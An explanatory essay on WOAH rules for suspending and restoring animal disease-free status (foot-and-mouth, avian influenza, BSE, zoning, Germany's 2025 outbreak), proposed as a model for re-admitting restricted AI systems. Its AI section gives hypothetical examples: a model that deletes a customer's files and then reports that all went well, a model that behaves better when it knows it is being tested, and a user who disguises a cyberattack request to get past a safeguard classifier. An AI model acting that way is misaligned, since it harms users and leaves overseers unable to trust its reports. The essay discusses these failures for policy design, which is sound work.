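# Recertifying an AI system as safe after an incident, with animal disease trade rules as a guide

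## What are animal disease trade rules, and why compare them with AI incidents?

Animal disease trade rules are international standards for what happens to a country's exports of livestock, meat and milk when a serious disease breaks out there. They set out how the country loses its disease-free status, which areas may keep trading, and what the country must prove to regain that status. Veterinary authorities have developed them over more than half a century.

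Artificial intelligence has no settled equivalent of these rules. When an AI system causes serious harm, or shows a failure that could have caused it, its developer or a government may place a restriction on it, meaning any limit on who may use the system or for what, up to complete withdrawal. Somebody must then decide when the system may return, and on what evidence. Governments already face this question, as the United States did when it restricted two of the AI company Anthropic's Claude models in June 2026 and later let them back. Re-admission means lifting a restriction after evidence that the developer has dealt with the fault. It needs a procedure, and animal health has an unusually complete one, though for a different kind of danger. No regulator, company or researcher appears to have proposed borrowing it for AI, so the comparison is exploratory.

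### WOAH, the Terrestrial Code and the SPS Agreement

The rules come from the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), an intergovernmental body in Paris. WOAH traces its founding to 1924, after rinderpest, a deadly cattle plague, struck Belgium (*Animal health receives as little as 0.6 percent of global health spending*, press release, May 2026). It has 183 Members (WOAH, *93rd General Session of the World Assembly of Delegates*, 2026), whose delegates meet every May to adopt standards.

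WOAH's standards for land animals make up the *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* (2024), or Terrestrial Code, which has a chapter for each major disease. According to its foreword, a commission of six elected members develops the text with outside experts, WOAH Members comment on new drafts twice a year, and the assembly of delegates adopts the result. The Code aims both to keep traded animals from spreading disease and to prevent import bans that the danger does not justify, and these aims are in tension. A procedure for recertifying AI systems would need both aims, since a regulator can let a faulty system back too early or keep a repaired one out for no good reason.

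The Code is not binding in itself. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, describes international technical standards as voluntary instruments, which states may write into their own law. The Code's influence on trade comes from the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members have accepted limits on how they use health rules against imports. Those limits are in the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, usually called the SPS Agreement ("phytosanitary" refers to plant health).

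The agreement lets every government protect health within its borders, but a government may not maintain a measure without sufficient scientific evidence. Where international standards exist, members must generally base their measures on them. For animal health, an annex names the standards of WOAH, under its old name, the International Office of Epizootics. A measure that conforms to the WOAH Code counts as necessary and is presumed legal. A government that wants to be stricter needs a scientific justification or a risk assessment, and an exporting country can demand its reasons and take the matter to WTO dispute settlement. When there is too little evidence, a government may act provisionally if it seeks the missing information and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

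An exporting country that claims an area is free of a disease must give the importer reasonable access for inspection and testing. It must also supply evidence that objectively demonstrates that the area is free and is "likely to remain" so. A country that has removed every infected animal, but left open the route by which the virus came in, has shown only that the area is free today.

### Two diseases

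Foot-and-mouth disease is a viral infection of cattle, pigs, sheep, goats and other cloven-hoofed animals. It causes fever and blisters in the mouth and on the feet. WOAH's *Foot and mouth disease* reports death rates of only 1 to 5 per cent among adult animals, though a fifth or more of the young may die, and people do not readily catch it. It is feared because it spreads easily without being noticed. The virus travels on animals, vehicles, clothing, feed and air currents. Signs appear 2 to 14 days after infection. Milk and semen can contain the virus up to four days before signs appear, and some animals still carry it after they recover.

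Avian influenza, or bird flu, infects poultry and wild birds, and occasionally people. WOAH's *Avian Influenza* divides the strains into low pathogenicity, which typically cause few or no signs of disease, and high pathogenicity, which can kill much of a flock. Some low-pathogenicity strains have become highly pathogenic after moving from wild birds into poultry. Migrating birds carry the virus across continents, and dirty boots and equipment carry it between farms. In the fifteen months to March 2026, countries and territories reported more than 2,000 high-pathogenicity outbreaks in poultry, and over 140 million poultry were lost or culled, according to WOAH's *The State of the World's Animal Health* (2026).

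When either disease appears in a country that was free of it, the usual response is stamping-out. WOAH's *Glossary* (2022) defines this as killing the affected and suspected animals in a herd or flock and, where appropriate, animals elsewhere that have been exposed to the infection through direct or indirect contact, then disposing of the carcasses and disinfecting the premises. Healthy animals die too, because nobody can tell in time which animals are incubating the virus.

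### What it costs to lose free status

Free status is the recognition that a country, or a defined part of one, is free of a given disease. WOAH grants it for foot-and-mouth disease and five others. According to Park (2025), in *WOAH FMD-free status and Official control programme*, a country must submit a dossier of 50 pages plus appendices, covering its veterinary services, laboratories, surveillance and plans for an outbreak. Outside experts and a scientific commission evaluate the dossier before the assembly votes. In May 2025, 81 Members held the status for foot-and-mouth disease, 13 of them only for zones within their territory. For avian influenza, a country may instead declare itself free and leave its trading partners to judge the claim. Rules for AI could borrow from either model, certification by an international body or self-declaration.

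Losing disease-free status can cost a country far more than the dead animals. *Experience of Germany on re-establishment of FMD free status without vaccination* (Kluge, 2025), by an official of Germany's agriculture ministry, describes an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease (FMD) in January 2025 in a herd of 14 water buffaloes near Berlin. Three of the animals were dead. It was Germany's first outbreak since 1988 and no second case followed, but the whole country lost its free status.

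German exports suffered at once because many shipments to buyers outside the European Union need a veterinary certificate that depends on the country's disease status. According to DairyNews.today's *Germany Faces Export Restrictions Following First Case of Foot-and-Mouth Disease* (2025), German authorities could no longer issue many of these certificates. Britain, South Korea and Mexico imposed bans within a week. Six days after the announcement, the head of the farm cooperatives' association put lost sales at more than 1 billion euros, according to a Reuters report carried in The Dairy Site's *German farmers group fears billion-euro loss from FMD* (2025). That was an early guess by an interested party, but the sums at risk were large. Britain alone had bought German pig meat worth £448 million and dairy products worth £283 million in the first ten months of 2024.

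WOAH restored Germany's status on 14 April 2025, as BMEL announced in *Germany free again from foot-and-mouth disease (FMD)*. Three months is quick compared with earlier cases. *Analysis of suspensions and recoveries of official foot and mouth disease free status* (2022), by researchers at WOAH and the Pan American Health Organization, counts 52 suspensions between 1996 and mid-2020 and examines 45 of them. The affected countries and zones took 3 to 106 months just to apply for recovery, with a median of 6 months in high-income countries and 26 in lower-middle-income ones.

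Some exporters also depend on a single facility for access to a market. Ncube (2026) reported in *Foot-and-Mouth Disease Shuts Botswana Out of the EU Beef Market* that when the disease hit Botswana in 2026, the country's only slaughterhouse permitted to supply the European Union was inside an affected area.

### AI systems and how they fail

An AI model is a computer program that has learned its behaviour from data, unlike an ordinary program, which follows rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that store what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Nobody can yet work out everything a model will do by examining its weights.

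The developer is the company or group that trains the model. Developers tend to release a model in successive versions, each with its own weights, and a new version may share much of its training with the one before. Deployment means making a version available for use in an app, in other companies' products, or as weights that anyone can download. Many developers also run a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that blocks dangerous requests or answers. The AI system a user interacts with includes the model, any safeguard classifier, and the instructions and software tools the developer has given the model. A developer can therefore make the system safer or less safe without changing the model.

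AI incidents fall into three kinds, according to where the fault lies.

- **Misuse after a safeguard fails.** A user might disguise a request for help with a cyberattack so that the classifier lets it through. The model does what the user wants, and the weak point is the barrier around it. The developer may be able to repair that by retraining the classifier, with the model's weights unchanged.
- **Harmful conduct by the model itself.** A model working on a long task with access to a customer's files might delete some of them to finish sooner, then report that all went well. Nobody asked for the harm, so a filter on dangerous requests may find nothing to block. The cause probably lies in how training shaped the model, which is harder to repair and much harder to prove repaired.
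- **Failure of a developer's safety process.** Staff might skip a required test, release the wrong version or leave a warning unanswered. Harm need not have followed yet. But the same staff and the same habits stand behind the company's other models, so the doubt extends to those too.

One incident can involve all three, but evidence that would settle one is little help in settling the others. For example, evidence that a classifier has improved doesn't show that a company has stopped skipping its tests.

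The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) explains that it can suspend a country's disease-free status after an outbreak, or when its scientific commission finds that the country no longer meets the conditions for that status. The second case resembles a failed safety process at an AI developer. A developer that skips its tests is like a country that has let its disease surveillance lapse and could have sick animals without knowing it.

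### Grounds for the comparison, and for doubt

Animal disease outbreaks and AI incidents can be compared because the people who have to decide whether it is safe again are in a similar position, even though a virus and a flaw in a computer program have little in common.

Animal diseases and AI faults can both be present without visible signs. The Code counts an infected animal as a case whether or not it shows clinical signs, so a healthy-looking herd is weak evidence that the disease is absent. Similarly, a model can handle thousands of ordinary requests well and still fail on a rare one.

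They also have to consider what else the problem may affect. Lorries, feed and purchased animals can spread disease between farms whose owners have never met. In AI, versions that share their training can share a flaw, every product built on a model inherits its weaknesses, and a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. A flawed model does not infect a sound one running beside it, so this is not strictly contagion. But in both fields, an authority that looks only where the problem surfaced will probably miss some of it.

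Much of the harm from a ban also falls on people who did nothing wrong. German farmers far from Berlin lost customers because of an outbreak in a herd of 14 buffaloes. Similarly, when an AI model is withdrawn, the firms and public services that built on it lose a tool they relied on. These losses create pressure to lift restrictions early and give anyone who finds the next fault a reason not to report it.

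Last, the regulator relies heavily on evidence from the party it regulates. WOAH judges a dossier compiled by the applicant country, and an AI developer likewise holds the weights, the usage records and most of the test results. WOAH prescribes in advance what the dossier must contain, and the SPS Agreement gives importing countries a right of access. These rules may be the most promising part of the system to copy, because they depend least on biology.

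There are serious reasons to doubt the comparison. Waiting periods for animal diseases rely on the virus's incubation period. *Infection with high pathogenicity avian influenza viruses* (2024), a chapter of WOAH's Code, sets a minimum of 28 days after stamping-out, or two incubation periods for a flock. An AI fault has no known incubation period. It can go unnoticed until somebody types the right words, so a month without incidents is weak evidence of safety. Laboratories can test for one known virus, but no test exists for unsafe behaviour in general, and no AI model has ever been free of faults in the way that Germany was free of foot-and-mouth disease. Unlike an infected cow, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Once strangers have downloaded a model's weights, there is no equivalent of stamping-out.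 The veterinary rules are also backed by a century-old organisation and a trade treaty, and AI has neither. Even with both, AI rules might not keep up with the technology. By Park's account, the Code's foot-and-mouth chapter was not updated between 2015 and 2024, while AI developers went through many generations of models.

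## How does a country lose its disease-free status, and how long must it wait to recover it?

WOAH grants official status for six diseases: foot-and-mouth disease, African horse sickness, classical swine fever, contagious bovine pleuropneumonia (a lung infection of cattle), peste des petits ruminants (a viral disease of sheep and goats) and bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease). A country that loses its status for one of these has to satisfy WOAH before it gets the status back. WOAH's *Standard Operating Procedures on suspension, recovery or withdrawal* (2023) sets out the steps. For other diseases, including avian influenza, each country decides for itself when it is free again.

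### Suspension

When foot-and-mouth disease breaks out in a free country, WOAH's Director General suspends the country's status without waiting for a committee. The Director General writes to the country's Delegate, its representative at WOAH, and WOAH posts a notice on its website at the same time. Free countries must also reconfirm every November that they still meet the conditions, and the Director General may suspend any that have not done so by the end of January.

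When WOAH has only a doubt, for instance about a country's yearly report, the Director General asks the country for an explanation by a set deadline. The Scientific Commission, a group of six experts, reviews the answer and decides whether the country keeps its status. It can first consult other specialists or send a mission to the country. The country keeps its status until the Commission decides.

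Suspension takes effect from the day the country stopped meeting the conditions, even if WOAH heard about it later. A government therefore can't extend its official free status by delaying a report, although its exporters may keep selling in the meantime. Importing countries can also use the date to work out which earlier shipments to worry about. If AI regulators adopted the same rule, they would date a restriction from the release of the faulty version, and customers would know which of their past results to check.

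All this depends on honest reporting. WOAH's *Recognition of the Foot and Mouth Disease Status of Members* (2026), the resolution that lists the free countries, requires Delegates to notify WOAH immediately if the disease appears in free territory. Under the resolution, WOAH relies on the Delegates' own declarations and accepts no responsibility if these are inaccurate or late.

WOAH's *Procedures for Official Recognition of an Animal Health Status* (2026), a draft revision of one of the Code's general chapters, lists exceptions under which a country keeps its disease-free status, such as when the disease turns up in imported animals still in quarantine or when a secure laboratory holds the virus. AI rules would need a similar exception because developers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in their own tests, and punishing them for finding it would discourage such testing.

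### Applying for recovery

A country that wants its status back sends WOAH a dossier. The main document follows a standard questionnaire in the Code and has the same 50-page limit as in a first application. The country also explains in a one-page summary how it has met each requirement. WOAH charges nothing for the assessment.

Staff in WOAH's Status Department read the dossier first and ask the country to fill any gaps. They then pass it to the president of the Scientific Commission, who decides whether the members will assess it at a meeting or by correspondence. Before deciding, the members can ask the country more questions, consult an expert on a particular point, or have a mission visit the country. The calendar for these applications is flexible, according to *Recovery of official FMD-free status*, a presentation by one of WOAH's disease status officers (Popovic, 2025).

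Granting a status for the first time takes longer, because the whole assembly of delegates has to vote on it at its yearly meeting. One official can suspend a status, and the assembly has authorized the six experts on the Scientific Commission to restore it without another vote. A similar division might suit AI. A regulator may have to restrict a model within hours on little evidence, but it can take longer to review the developer's case for returning the model to use.

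If the Commission approves the application, WOAH announces the decision on its website, and the status normally returns that day. The Commission's assessment appears in its next meeting report. If the Commission refuses, the Director General sends the country a letter with the reasons, and WOAH publishes neither the letter nor the assessment. Importing countries see only that the suspension continues, so they cannot tell a country that was refused from one that has not yet applied. Outsiders also cannot work out how often the Commission refuses. Confidentiality may make governments more willing to share unflattering data, but in AI it would also prevent other developers from learning from the reasons for a refusal.

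A country can apply again after a refusal. It has two years from the suspension to recover its status, or three for African horse sickness. If it misses this deadline, WOAH withdraws the status and the country must apply through the procedure for new applicants, at a reduced fee. For foot-and-mouth disease this fee is 3,500 euros, or half that for the least developed countries. The delay matters much more than the fee, because the country must now wait for a vote of the assembly.

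Few countries seek to recover disease-free status in any one year. The Scientific Commission reviewed three applications for recovery in the year to May 2026, according to WOAH's *Activities of the Specialist Commissions* (2026). Most of its work on status concerned countries that wanted recognition for the first time or already had it.

### Yearly reconfirmation

A country listed as free of foot-and-mouth disease must show every year that it still qualifies. If it does not vaccinate, it must have had no infection for at least the past 12 months. Its veterinary authority must know of every herd of susceptible animals, have legal power over all of them, and know where susceptible wild animals live. The country must also keep up its surveillance and import controls, and enforce a ban on vaccination.

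The Scientific Commission examined 36 yearly reports in depth in the year to May 2026. Some disease-free countries import animals or animal products from places without free status and use safeguards other than those in the Code. The Commission recommended that these countries document by 2029 that their safeguards work as well as the Code's.

Many governments think the yearly exercise has become too burdensome. At the assembly in May 2026, Slovakia argued on behalf of the European Union's 27 members that a yearly declaration and prompt notification of outbreaks should be enough. They and several other European countries then abstained on changes to the foot-and-mouth chapter, and WOAH's *Final Report of the 93rd General Session* (2026) records 33 abstentions in all. When Cyprus made a related complaint, Cristóbal Zepeda, the president of the Scientific Commission, replied that the Commission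 had made the checks more thorough to make official status more credible.

WOAH is testing a shorter form for countries that are free without vaccination. Its questions are more direct, and it sets criteria for when a country must attach documents. WOAH also ran a survey of its members about official status until 15 September 2026. An AI regulator that asked for full evidence at every renewal would probably hear the same complaint about the burden from developers. If it accepted a signed statement instead, it might learn of a lapse only after the next incident.

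### Self-declaration

For diseases outside the list of six, a country can declare itself free and ask WOAH to publish the declaration. Under the draft revision of the Code's general chapter, the country has to show that farmers and vets are required to report the disease, document the disease's absence or eradication, and describe how it monitors for the disease and keeps it out. WOAH's staff screen the declaration before publishing it, but publication does not mean that WOAH endorses the claim. The Delegate alone is responsible for its accuracy.

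An outbreak normally ends a self-declared status. The country can reclaim it by making a new declaration as soon as it believes it meets the Code's conditions, because no outside body has to accept its evidence.

AI developers already do something similar when they publish their own safety assessments of new models. WOAH's rules are stricter in one respect, because they specify the subjects a declaration must cover. WOAH also does not publish self-declarations for the six diseases with official status, so a country can't use one to bypass a refusal by the Scientific Commission.

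### Waiting periods for foot-and-mouth disease

WOAH's *Infection with Foot and Mouth Disease Virus* (2024), the Code's chapter on the disease, sets a minimum waiting period for each way of handling an outbreak and distinguishes two kinds of free status. Most free countries forbid vaccination, so that any antibodies in their animals indicate infection. Others vaccinate their animals routinely and have shown that the virus is not spreading among them. In May 2026, only Paraguay and Uruguay held this second status for their whole territory, though several countries held it for zones.

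Either kind of country may use emergency vaccination during an outbreak to slow the virus. The waiting period then depends on what happens to the vaccinated animals.

| Status before the outbreak | Response to the outbreak | Minimum wait | Start of the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free without vaccination | Stamping-out, no emergency vaccination | 3 months | Disposal of the last animal killed |
| Free without vaccination | Stamping-out and emergency vaccination, then slaughter of all vaccinated animals | 3 months | Disposal of the last animal killed or slaughter of the vaccinated animals, whichever is later |
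| Free without vaccination | Stamping-out and emergency vaccination, with some or all vaccinated animals left alive | 6 months, or 3 with extra evidence | Disposal of the last animal killed or the last vaccination, whichever is later |
| Free without vaccination, changing to free with vaccination | Stamping-out and continued vaccination | 6 months | Disposal of the last animal killed |
| Free with vaccination | Stamping-out and emergency vaccination | 6 months, or 3 with extra evidence | Disposal of the last animal killed |
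| Free with vaccination | Emergency vaccination, no stamping-out | 12 months | Detection of the last case |

If a country practises stamping-out, the three-month wait starts only once it has finished removing infected animals. If vets find another infected herd two months later, they must kill and dispose of those animals too, and the three months start again. Without stamping-out, the wait can only start from the last detected case, which is weaker evidence that the virus has gone, so the wait is longer.

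The same idea could apply to AI, with the waiting period starting when the developer has switched off the last copy of a faulty version. An inspector could check when that happened, whereas the date of the last reported incident would depend on how hard people were looking.

Vaccinated animals lengthen the wait because they make it harder to tell whether the virus is still present. They can carry it without falling ill, and vaccination itself produces antibodies. The country therefore needs a survey that can distinguish infected animals from those that are only vaccinated. It can shorten the wait from six months to a minimum of three by submitting sufficient evidence that the unvaccinated animals are not infected and that the virus is not spreading among the vaccinated ones.

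The shortened periods in the table do not apply to every country. A country that was free without vaccination and does not use stamping-out must meet the ordinary conditions again, including 12 months without infection. A country that was free with vaccination and responds without emergency vaccination must also meet the ordinary conditions for its status again, including 24 months of surveillance.

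A country must do more than wait to regain its status. Each waiting period sets the earliest point at which it can do so, and the country must carry out surveillance throughout. It should apply only when it meets all the requirements, and it regains its status only after WOAH accepts the evidence. A country that disposed of its last infected animal, did nothing else and applied a year later would fail. A suspended AI model could go just as long without an incident simply because nobody was using it.

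Germany took three months to recover its status in 2025, close to the minimum. Most of the country already had it back in mid-March, according to The Dairy Site's *Germany regains foot-and-mouth-free status*, because Germany had drawn a containment zone around the outbreak. Germany and Hungary, which had its own outbreak in March 2025, are both on the list of free countries that the assembly adopted in May 2026.

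The waiting periods in the table still applied after the May 2026 assembly. The delegates amended three of the chapter's articles, on the two kinds of free status and on when a country counts as infected, but left the article on recovery alone. The copy of the chapter published by WOAH (2024) dates its first adoption to 1968 and its latest update to 2024. The draft resolution that WOAH (2026) put before the delegates kept the proposed wording unchanged. WOAH (2026) had explained in February that the amendments were meant to bring the chapter into line with those on other diseases. The changes are small. WOAH's *Infection with Foot and Mouth Disease Virus*, as amended, now refers to the Code's chapter on import risk analysis among the conditions for free status.

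### Why avian influenza has a shorter wait

For high-pathogenicity avian influenza, a country must wait at least 28 days after it completes stamping-out, which includes disinfecting the last affected premises, and must find no further infection in its poultry during that time. This is twice the Code's 14-day incubation period, which is for a whole flock. A single bird may fall ill within a few days, but an infection takes longer to spread through a flock and become noticeable. If one infected bird had escaped detection, two incubation periods should be enough for its flock to show signs.

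Until 2021 the Code required a wait of three months, rather than 28 days. The shorter wait matters a great deal to exporters, particularly because wild birds may bring the virus back within the year. Belgium, for example, regained its free status under the 28-day rule in January 2024. Like any self-declared status, one regained this way lasts only until the next outbreak in poultry.

The rule may change again. In February 2026 WOAH asked its members to comment on proposed revisions to several articles of the avian influenza chapter, including the one on recovery. The assembly did not vote on the revisions in May.

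The Code also uses a 14-day incubation period for foot-and-mouth disease. The three-month wait for that disease is more than six incubation periods, while the wait for avian influenza is only two, so the incubation period cannot by itself explain how long a country must wait. Other differences between the diseases also matter. Highly pathogenic avian influenza kills so many birds that four weeks without illness is fairly good evidence that a flock is free of the virus. Foot-and-mouth disease can be mild enough to miss, and in some cattle and sheep the virus persists in the throat for more than 28 days after infection. However, according to the Code's foot-and-mouth chapter, African buffalo are the only such carriers proven to pass the virus on.

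For peste des petits ruminants, the wait is six months from the disinfection of the last affected premises, according to Popovic. In each case, WOAH's members have had to choose how much remaining doubt to accept, within limits set by biology. People who write rules for AI would face the same choice without an incubation period to start from. They could still set a minimum period for an investigation, since engineers need time to find a fault and test a repair.

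### BSE and the 90-day investigation

A country does not automatically lose its status over a case of BSE. The disease destroys the brain of infected cattle, usually after an incubation period of several years. Unlike foot-and-mouth disease, it does not spread from cow to cow. Cattle catch the classical form from feed that contains the remains of infected cattle. The risk therefore depends mostly on whether a country's controls keep such material out of feed, and WOAH rates countries on that risk instead of listing them as free.

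A country with a good rating has a date from which the risk of recycling the infection through feed has been negligible. A sick animal born before that date may have been infected before the controls worked. If the animal was born later, the controls may have failed, and the country has 90 days after the case is confirmed to send WOAH the results of an investigation.

The country has to show that it has controlled any source of infection it identified and that the risk of recycling has remained negligible throughout. WOAH suspends the status only if the country misses the deadline or the evidence is unconvincing, and it backdates the suspension to the day the case was confirmed. The country then has two years to recover the status. WOAH may lower the rating from "negligible" to "controlled" risk when it restores it.

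This approach is safe only because BSE spreads slowly and by a known route, so an infected cow does not endanger the herd next door during the 90-day investigation. Foot-and-mouth disease could spread across a continent if authorities investigated for three months before imposing any restrictions.

The BSE rule may be a better guide for some AI incidents than the foot-and-mouth rule. Suppose a model has deleted a customer's files, and the developer says a test it already runs should have caught the fault. A regulator could leave the model in use for a fixed time while the developer investigated, and restrict it if the explanation was late or unconvincing. The regulator would first need some reason to think the harm would not grow in the meantime. If users had found a way to make a model help with cyberattacks and were sharing the method, the regulator would have no such reason, and immediate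 restriction would make more sense.

The rule also rewards a country for understanding what went wrong. But under the foot-and-mouth rules, even a country that can fully explain its outbreak loses its status on the first day.

### How long recoveries have taken

Minimum waits are a poor guide to how long countries take to recover their status. *Analysis of suspensions and recoveries of official foot and mouth disease* examines 45 suspensions since 1996, 23 of zones and 22 of whole countries. The country or zone recovered its status in 40 cases. The study followed each case for at most 36 months, so the other five may have recovered later.

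Countries that used stamping-out alone, or vaccinated animals and then removed them, took a median of 6 months to recover their status, compared with 21 months for countries that kept the vaccinated animals alive. The present rules account for only a small part of this gap, since they add at most three months for keeping vaccinated animals. Countries that keep them also have to prove that the virus is not circulating among those animals, which is difficult and expensive.

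Countries that kept their vaccinated animals may also have had worse outbreaks. The researchers tried to account for such differences using a statistical model with several factors. At any given time, a country that kept its vaccinated animals was still about a ninth as likely to reach the point of applying as one that had used stamping-out alone. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only 45 cases.

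These results help explain why exporting countries kill healthy animals. Earlier work cited in the study found that letting vaccinated animals live makes an outbreak cheaper to control, but that the saving is far smaller than the trade lost during the longer recovery. A waiting period therefore affects how a country responds to an outbreak, as well as the aftermath. If AI rules let a developer return sooner after withdrawing a model than after repairing it in place, developers would withdraw models they could have repaired, and the people who relied on those models would lose them.

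Richer countries recovered faster, with upper-middle-income countries in between at a median of 14 months. The researchers think money for surveillance and emergency response is a plausible reason, but they warn against overinterpreting the result because national income does not measure what a country spends on its vets. Each additional official vet per 100,000 livestock was independently associated with a 5 per cent higher rate of recovery.

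Each extra day between detecting the disease and imposing controls was also associated with an 11 per cent lower rate of recovery. Countries that had been disease-free for less than a year when the disease struck took a median of 14 months to recover, against 8 for the others. The researchers suggest that WOAH should follow countries more closely in the first year after it grants or restores their status. A newly re-admitted AI system might deserve the same extra attention.

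The study found no link between recovery time and emergency exercises held before the outbreak. Only four of the 45 countries and zones had held any, which is too few to conclude that exercises do not help.

All these times run from suspension to the day the country applied, because the study was meant to measure how quickly countries became ready, not how quickly WOAH worked. Exporters also had to wait for WOAH's decision, which may have taken months more. Nearly nine in ten of the suspensions happened before 2012, and the Code's waiting periods changed several times during the study period. The study also excludes every country that first regained its status for only part of its territory, as Germany later did, so it cannot show how much time zoning saves.

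## How can part of a country, or one company, keep trading during an outbreak?

The Terrestrial Code offers three ways to keep or resume trade while a disease is still present in a country. The government can define a zone, a part of the country with its own animal health status. A company can set up a compartment, a group of animals that it protects through shared biosecurity (precautions that keep infection out), even if its farms are hundreds of miles apart. Exporters can keep selling certain products whatever the country's status, mostly because processing destroys the virus.

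### What every zone needs

WOAH's *Zoning and Compartmentalisation* (2024), the Code's general chapter on the subject, keeps freedom from disease across the whole country as the final goal. Countries that find this hard to reach or keep can use zones. The veterinary authority sets each zone's boundaries, which may be natural, artificial or legal, and makes them public.

A virus can cross the zone's boundary, so the authority must also keep the animals inside apart from those outside. It has to control the movement of livestock, and of vehicles and equipment that could carry infection, and take account of wild animals and the health of neighbouring herds. Animals must be identified, individually or by herd, and the authority needs good records of what enters and leaves. Otherwise an inspector at a slaughterhouse couldn't tell which side of the boundary a cow came from. In a free zone, the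 authority must continue surveillance to show that the disease is still absent.

A country can divide itself into several disease-free zones before any outbreak. If WOAH has officially recognised them, an outbreak in one does not suspend the free status of the others, according to Park (2026) in *WOAH Standards on Zoning*. Park adds that zones can be inconvenient and costly to maintain. Most governments seem to see them as an emergency measure. In a WOAH survey on the use of zoning from 2018 to 2022, 89 per cent of members cited an outbreak in their own country as a purpose, and 73 per cent cited securing exports of animal products (Paquier, 2026, *Implementation of WOAH Standards on zoning and compartmentalisation*).

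To restrict only part of an AI system's use, a regulator would need similar records of which version each customer had used, when, and with which safeguards. But it would have to draw its boundaries based on shared weights, because AI faults do not spread by contact.

### Protection zones

A country can set up a protection zone before the disease arrives, for example along the border with an infected neighbour. Inside the zone, the authority tightens movement controls, increases surveillance and may vaccinate. For foot-and-mouth disease, the country must also run awareness campaigns for farmers, vets and the public, and WOAH must accept the country's evidence before the zone is considered established.

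If an outbreak then occurs inside the protection zone, the rest of the country keeps its free status, provided the controls stop the disease from spreading and allow the country to set up a containment zone. If a country that is free without vaccination vaccinates animals in the protection zone, only that zone's status is suspended.

A protection zone for foot-and-mouth disease can last up to 24 months after WOAH approves it, if its status has not changed. Within that time, the country must either lift the zone or apply to have it recognised as permanent. A group of outside experts convened by WOAH (2025) saw no epidemiological need for the limit but accepted that it may matter for the procedure of granting official status.

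### Containment zones

When foot-and-mouth disease appears in a free country outside any protection zone, the whole country loses its status. A containment zone lets most of it recover early. The government draws a boundary round all the linked outbreaks and shows WOAH that the disease has not gone beyond it. Article 4.4.7 of the Code gives the general rules, and Article 8.8.10, in WOAH's foot-and-mouth chapter, adds more for that disease. Together they require the country to:

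1. impose a standstill on farms as soon as it suspects the disease, and control the movement of animals and goods in the country
2. tighten these controls once it confirms the disease
3. trace the infection back towards its likely source and forward to wherever it may have spread, showing that the outbreaks are linked and all lie inside the boundary
4. use stamping-out or another effective emergency strategy to eradicate the disease
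5. make the animals inside the zone identifiable as belonging to it
6. increase surveillance in the rest of the country and find no infection there.

The link between outbreaks matters because an unexplained case suggests that the virus arrived by a second route, which may have carried it elsewhere too. The first step matters because infected animals could leave the farm while vets wait for a laboratory result.

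The Code allows two forms of containment zone. Both use a period of 28 days, or two incubation periods.

| | Single zone | Inner and outer zone |
|---|---|---|
| What the country must show | No new case in the zone for at least 28 days after disposal of the last detected case | No outbreak in the outer zone for at least 28 days after controls begin |
| Where cases may continue | Nowhere | In the inner zone |
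| Which new case ends the arrangement | Any case in the zone | Any case in the outer zone |

The single zone suits a small outbreak that ends quickly. In a larger outbreak, vets might still be finding infected herds six weeks after the first, and each discovery would restart the single zone's 28 days. With an inner and outer zone, the country could already seek approval by then if the outer zone had stayed free of disease since the controls began. The outer zone has to separate the infected area from the rest of the country, so the restrictions also apply to some farms that have had no disease.

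Whichever form the country chooses, the free status of the area outside the containment zone stays suspended until WOAH approves the zone. That area can then regain free status without completing the waiting period otherwise required. If a new case ends the arrangement, WOAH withdraws its approval and the whole country loses its free status again. To regain it, the country must meet the full recovery requirements, including a waiting period of at least three months.

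The infected area must also recover within 24 months of the zone's approval, or WOAH suspends the disease-free status of the rest of the country. This stops a government from leaving one region infected indefinitely while the others trade under the same approval.

AI regulators could copy the combination of early relief and automatic reversal. A developer that showed a fault was confined to one version could keep its other versions in use, but if the same fault appeared in any of them, the regulator would restrict them all. The developer would then have a good reason to investigate thoroughly before saying the other versions were unaffected. It would also have a reason to keep quiet about a later failure, so the regulator would need its own access to incident records.

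The WOAH expert group found the present rules cumbersome. Establishing how outbreaks are linked takes time, but a containment zone has to be set up quickly. The rules also allow a country only one containment zone, which the group thought unworkable for large countries. If outbreaks occur far apart, a single boundary can enclose disease-free areas between them.

A draft chapter from February 2026, WOAH's *Application of Zoning*, would allow several containment zones at once. It would also drop the requirement to show that the outbreaks are linked, but every outbreak would still have to be inside a containment zone. The draft is not in force. WOAH's members had until 3 July 2026 to comment, according to *WOAH Standards on Zoning and Compartmentalisation* (Murai, 2026). Murai, a vice-president of the commission that drafts the Code, says the work began because the commission noticed from members'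 comments in 2023 that many did not fully understand containment and protection zones.

### Germany in 2025

Germany's outbreak was close to an ideal case for a containment zone, because only one herd was infected and the disease did not spread. The authorities killed all the susceptible animals on the infected farm, within one kilometre of it, and on one farm that had been in contact with it. They also ordered a 72-hour standstill for cloven-hoofed animals in Berlin and the surrounding state of Brandenburg, and later extended it.

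To trace the infection, investigators followed the routes of a vet and of a lorry that collected dead animals. *Foot and Mouth Disease (FMD) in DEU* (2025), a presentation by Germany's deputy chief veterinary officer that WOAH published, describes the testing. Vets sampled farms within three kilometres of the outbreak three times, a week apart, and those between three and ten kilometres away twice, two weeks apart. Across Germany, laboratories had tested 9,912 kept cloven-hoofed animals since the start of December, and 12 were positive, all from the outbreak. Another 1,719 tests, on wild animals, were negative.

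The containment zone covered 117 square kilometres, or about 0.03 per cent of Germany. It held 36 farms and other establishments with 1,700 susceptible animals, more than four-fifths of them sheep.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | WOAH suspends Germany's free status | 0 |
| 16 February | Germany applies for a containment zone | 38 |
| 20 February | WOAH sends further questions | 42 |
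| 28 February | Germany answers them | 50 |
| 12 March | WOAH approves the zone and the rest of Germany regains its status | 62 |
| 2 April | Germany applies for recovery inside the zone | 83 |
| 14 April | The whole country is free again | 95 |

Because of the zone, most of Germany regained its free status 33 days earlier. WOAH took 24 days to approve the zone, including the eight that Germany needed to answer questions. Most of the 62 days had passed before Germany applied. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because Germany had to show 28 days without a new case. But officials only began working out their strategy with WOAH and others in early February, and a country with a half-written dossier might have saved a week or so. The second application went faster. By Kluge's account, Germany sent it shortly before the three-month waiting period ended, so that WOAH's assessment overlapped with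 the last days of the wait.

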